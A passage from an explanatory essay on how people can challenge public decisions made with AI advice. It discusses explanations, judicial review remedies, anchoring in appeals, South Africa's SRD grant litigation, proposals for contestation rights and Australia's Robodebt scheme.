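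Proactive explanations would reach the nine in ten people who never ask. If the software filled in most of the text and an officer needed ten minutes to complete each one, 1,200 explanations would take 200 hours a year, compared with 120 hours for explanations on request. The legal case is weaker than the economic one, because Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to obtain an explanation, and guidelines can hardly turn that into a duty to send one unasked. BEUC accepts that legislation may be necessary if guidelines prove insufficient. Its paper starts with decisions "made or supported by" AI but then uses narrower wording. It describes Article 86 as covering decisions based "mainly" on AI output and asks for proactive explanations of "an automated decision", so a housing office could reply that an officer made its decision.

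Releasing the advice itself takes little work when it is a simple score, because the office can print a result such as "low priority" in the letter. A number such as 31 would need the scale and the cut-off beside it. Longer outputs are harder to release. A ranking may contain other applicants' data, which the office would have to remove, and an officer's exchange with a language model may include tentative thoughts about the case. Officers who expect applicants to read those exchanges might ask the model fewer useful questions, or put them to a chatbot on their own phones, where the office keeps no record. The office could reduce that risk by releasing what the model wrote about the applicant and withholding the officer's tentative remarks, unless a court needs them.

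## What a successful challenge leads to

If the housing applicant learns about the score and proves that the refusal was unlawful, the outcome depends on who hears her challenge. Proving it does not by itself give her priority on the waiting list.

| Remedy | Who can order it | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing the refusal and sending the case back | The High Court, on judicial review | Priority, because the office may lawfully refuse her again |
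| A fresh decision on the merits | An appeal tribunal, or the office itself on internal review | Often the tribunal, because legislation has to create one |
| Correction of her data | A data protection regulator or a court, if the office will not do it | A duty on the office to reopen the refusal |
| Compensation | A civil court | Priority |

The *Senior Courts Act 1981* lists the orders that the High Court in England and Wales can make on judicial review. The court can replace a decision with its own only if a court or tribunal made the original, so it cannot replace a housing officer's refusal.

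A merits appeal can settle the matter. In Australia, someone refused a social security payment can first ask Services Australia for a formal review, which the agency aims to finish within 49 days. They can then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can make a new decision itself or send the case back to the agency.

Correction works best for plain facts. If the tool counted another person's income as an applicant's, the office has to fix the record. The office can more easily defend a score of "low priority" by replying that the record accurately shows what the tool calculated.

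English courts do not award damages just because a public body acted unlawfully. Data protection law allows compensation, including for distress, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must have suffered damage from the breach. To be compensated for losing her priority, the applicant would have to prove that the breach caused the refusal, and she probably could not prove that with statistics alone.

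### When the answer would have been the same

She can also prove that the refusal was unlawful and still get no remedy. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act has required the High Court to refuse relief if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for her would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct (Green and Rowlands, 2026, *Making a difference*). The court may disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest. The rule saves authorities from repeating decisions over mistakes that changed nothing, such as when the applicant earned twice the income limit and would be refused again.

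The rule is awkward when her complaint is that the officer deferred to the score instead of exercising judgment, because the court has to predict the result of a judgment that nobody made. The office might argue that its officers refuse 95% of applicants with a low score, so they would have refused her too. But that figure shows how closely officers follow the tool. If a court accepted this argument, the offices whose staff deferred most would have the best defence.

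The court needs to know what officers would have done if they had judged the case themselves. In the first hypothetical office compared earlier, they would have refused 70 of the 95 people anyway (74%), including 10 of the 35 borderline applicants (29%). In the stricter office, they would have refused 94 of the 95 (99%).

No court has said what percentage counts as "highly likely", but it is clearly more than 50%. The Court of Appeal quashed the closure of an adult education centre in Bromley although the same outcome was "possible, perhaps probable, but not highly likely", as Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* puts it. A figure of 74% arguably fits that description. The applicant could therefore lose a claim for compensation, because the advice probably did not cause her refusal, and still have the refusal quashed.

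A 2025 immigration case, *Hippolyte*, is closer to her complaint. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) explains that the High Court found the Home Secretary had fettered her discretion but refused relief because the outcome was highly likely to have been the same. The Court of Appeal reversed that refusal, which Jackson notes in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* no appeal court had done before. According to Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025), a public authority that relies on the test now normally needs evidence, usually a witness statement.

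The officer is the housing office's obvious witness, but can only guess what the decision would have been without the score. The office could get better evidence by giving the file to several colleagues who have not seen the score or the first decision. If all of them refuse the applicant after reading the medical letter, the court has good reason to withhold a remedy.

Australian courts ask a similar question earlier, when deciding whether an error made the decision invalid. Under the High Court of Australia's 2024 ruling in *LPDT*, an error is normally material if there is a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without it. The person challenging the decision must prove what happened, but the court described the threshold as undemanding. Some errors, such as apparent bias, need no separate proof of materiality.

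The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an officer who read the letter would have granted priority. An English court could find it highly likely that the officer would still have refused, and withhold a remedy, while an Australian court could call 10% a realistic possibility and set the refusal aside. The Australian test suits complaints about displaced judgment better, because the judge does not have to predict the decision as precisely.

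### Whether the second reviewer should see the score

If the applicant wins, the office gives her file to a second officer. The same "low priority" label may appear as soon as that officer opens it.

A second review is most useful when its mistakes are independent of those in the first. If two officers each miss 30% of wrong refusals independently, both will miss only 9%. If the second officer follows the first, or both follow the AI's score, 30% of the wrong refusals will remain uncorrected. If the second officer sees the score, the share will probably be somewhere in between.

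Nobody appears to have tested appeals against decisions made with AI advice for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion one has already seen, but experiments in other settings suggest a real risk. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high total chose 7.8 months on average, compared with 5.3 months for those who rolled a low one. In another 2006 study, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to match years earlier, and said that the prints came from a well-known mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer reported a match. Both studies were small, and neither involved a score that carried real information.

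Hiding the score helps protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them reject some good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right.

That drawback is easier to accept at the review stage, because the score has already influenced the case once. The second officer should read the file and any new evidence, write down a provisional answer, and only then open the score and the first officer's reasons. The score has to be opened at some point because the applicant may complain about the score itself, and someone has to answer her. The office could hold back that part of her complaint until the second officer has recorded a provisional answer.

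### An appeal that repeats the first check

The appeal process for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could hardly correct anything. The grant, introduced in May 2020 for unemployed adults and later extended to adults with little or no income, now pays R370 a month to about eight million people. No official signs the original decisions, so they are not nominally human, but a housing office that reviewed refusals by running its tool again would have the same problem.

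Software checks grant applicants against government databases and checks with their banks how much money they received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused. In *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, May (2026) describes Buhle Sibya, who lost the grant in January 2023 after the bank check found additional income. She told the court that her only income had been R1,000 towards her mother's burial. A manager at the agency that runs the grant told May's organisation that IT staff responded to complaints about the bank check by looking for a mistake by the program. That review would catch an error in the addition, but Sibya's complaint was that the money should not have counted.

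Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, report that appeals accepted no new evidence and only reran the same automated checks. One applicant had failed the bank check after receiving payments for clothes that the applicant's mother sewed for church members, and an appeal would not have let the applicant explain this. Of the people surveyed who had applied, 84% had appealed at least once and 5.3% had ever won. The survey comes from the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that sued the government. It deliberately sought out poor people who had missed at least one payment, so it cannot show how often the system is wrong overall.

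The High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge, Twala (2025), recorded that the government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. He called for "a complete rehearing" that allows further evidence, and deleted the word "not" from the regulation's phrase barring new information. He also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and struck down the rules behind the database and bank checks.

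None of this has helped applicants yet, because the government's appeal suspended the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, reserved judgment, and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

At that hearing, counsel for the social development department argued that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct the relevant database. The appeal tribunal then verifies the information, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. This could help someone who is still listed as employed in an old record. It would not help Sibya, because her bank had recorded the deposit correctly and no database shows that it was for a funeral.

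Counsel for the other side told the judges that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag". But an appeal that repeats the first check on the same data will nearly always produce the same answer, right or wrong, so a low success rate reveals almost nothing about the original decisions. The design of the South African appeal is better evidence against it than the success rate.

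### Designing a right to contest

In 2021 the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban considered what a right to contest AI decisions should look like, including decisions that AI only helps a person make. Legislators can prescribe the procedure in detail or leave it open. They can also give people only a procedure, or add a legal right that determines who should win. Kaminski and Urban illustrate the four combinations with existing laws:

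| | Detailed procedure | Open procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | US rules on removing copyrighted material from websites | Article 22(3) of the GDPR |
| Procedure and a substantive right | US rules on credit card billing errors | The EU's "right to be forgotten" in search results |

The credit card rules are the most useful model for the housing applicant. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and it may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, so the customer knows what to show. A housing version could keep the applicant's place in the queue while the office reconsiders, so that she does not lose a flat by waiting.

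Detailed procedures can create bad incentives. The copyright rules protect a website from liability if it removes material promptly after a complaint, so it has good reason to remove the material before checking whether the complaint is valid. The person who posted the material then has to object. Article 22(3), by contrast, gives too little detail. It requires the organisation to hear the person but does not say what would oblige it to change its decision. The right to be forgotten does give people a ground for winning, but the search company has to weigh privacy against the public's interest in each case.

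Housing priority depends partly on judgment, so no rule could define every wrong decision as precisely as one can define a billing error. The law could still require the office to reverse a refusal that is based on a wrong fact, and to reconsider the whole case if the officer missed relevant evidence. It could set the deadlines and leave the rest to the reviewer.

A procedure that looks good on paper may still be too hard to use alone. In interviews for *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), people discussed a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviews suggested that their ability to contest its results depended on officials and outside helpers. In a separate online experiment about loans, explanations and a means of appeal made the process seem fairer, but an office could easily make its process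 seem fairer without making its decisions more accurate.

### A human decision or a better machine

Kaminski and Urban would give people a way to challenge individual results. Others want a right to have a human decide. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a ban on machines in some kinds of decision. The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects the general idea. (He is not the Huq who wrote about the duty to inquire.)

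Aziz Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none supports a general right: that humans decide more accurately overall, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines do not reason about individuals, and that machine decisions harm society more widely. In one of his examples, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective tool for finding defective water pipes after residents put pressure on the city, and human decision-makers then found them at a far lower rate. He would usually address unfairness, invasions of privacy and discrimination by giving people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

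In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of needing urgent housing should turn out to need it. Calibration is useful but not enough on its own. If 30 of every 100 applicants need urgent housing, a tool that gives all 100 a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who needs it. A tool that doesn't use medical letters could also be calibrated and still miss the most important fact in one applicant's case. Aziz Huq's proposal therefore works only if "well-calibrated" means more than it does in statistics, as his concern with due process and discrimination suggests it should.

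Some scholars would object to a machine making the decision even if it were accurate. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, and a machine cannot be. This argument is stronger when applied to a criminal jury than to a housing office with thousands of forms. Adams-Prassl accepts that the right to a human decision has failed but would keep people involved before and after the decision.

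An anecdote in Aziz Huq's own article supports keeping human review at the end of the process. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A better tool might have prevented it, but even a good tool will sometimes confuse two people. Huq thinks the dispute is really about when humans take part, and much of what he says about the first decision is compatible with human review after a refusal.

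His proposal also has an advantage when a person signs the decision, because the housing applicant could demand that the office test its tool and would not have to prove how carefully the officer thought. But calibration can only be measured across many decisions, so to show that the tool was badly calibrated, she would need results for hundreds of other applicants.

### One applicant or three hundred

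A faulty system can keep running after individuals win challenges against it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used averaged annual income to claim that people had been overpaid benefits. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several individual cases that this method did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the rulings were not published, and the scheme continued until 2019. A class action that settled in 2020 won A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds the government had already promised.

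The housing office could likewise give the winning applicant priority and go on ignoring the other 299 medical letters it receives each year. A challenge to the tool itself could help all 300 people. It can also rely on patterns that can't be seen in any single file. An organisation can bring this kind of challenge, as the teachers' union did in Houston.

Such challenges also have limits. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a compensation claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because a court could not award damages without examining what had happened to each of them. In another 2021 case, the same court held that a policy is unlawful if it tells staff to act unlawfully, and that the test is not how often things go wrong. An instruction never to depart from the score would therefore be better evidence against the housing office than a high error rate.

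A system-wide order may also be expensive. Counsel for South Africa's Treasury told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the wider relief sought would cost between R93 billion and R109 billion. In the High Court, Twala had left the size of the grant to the government but ordered it to produce a plan for increasing it. The case is still not over nearly four years after Sibya lost her grant, which is a good reason to let people use a quick individual review while a larger case continues.

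Since 2022, English judges have had more choice over how to deal with past decisions. Monckton Chambers' *New quashing orders and abolition of Cart judicial reviews under JRCA 2022* (2023) explains that a court can limit a quashing order to the future. The government wanted this option to avoid "severe administrative or economic consequences". If a court used it against the housing office's policy on scores, the office would have to change its practice, but people it had already refused could not rely on the ruling. The court could instead suspend the order for a few months, on condition that officers reread the medical letters of everyone the office had refused under the policy.
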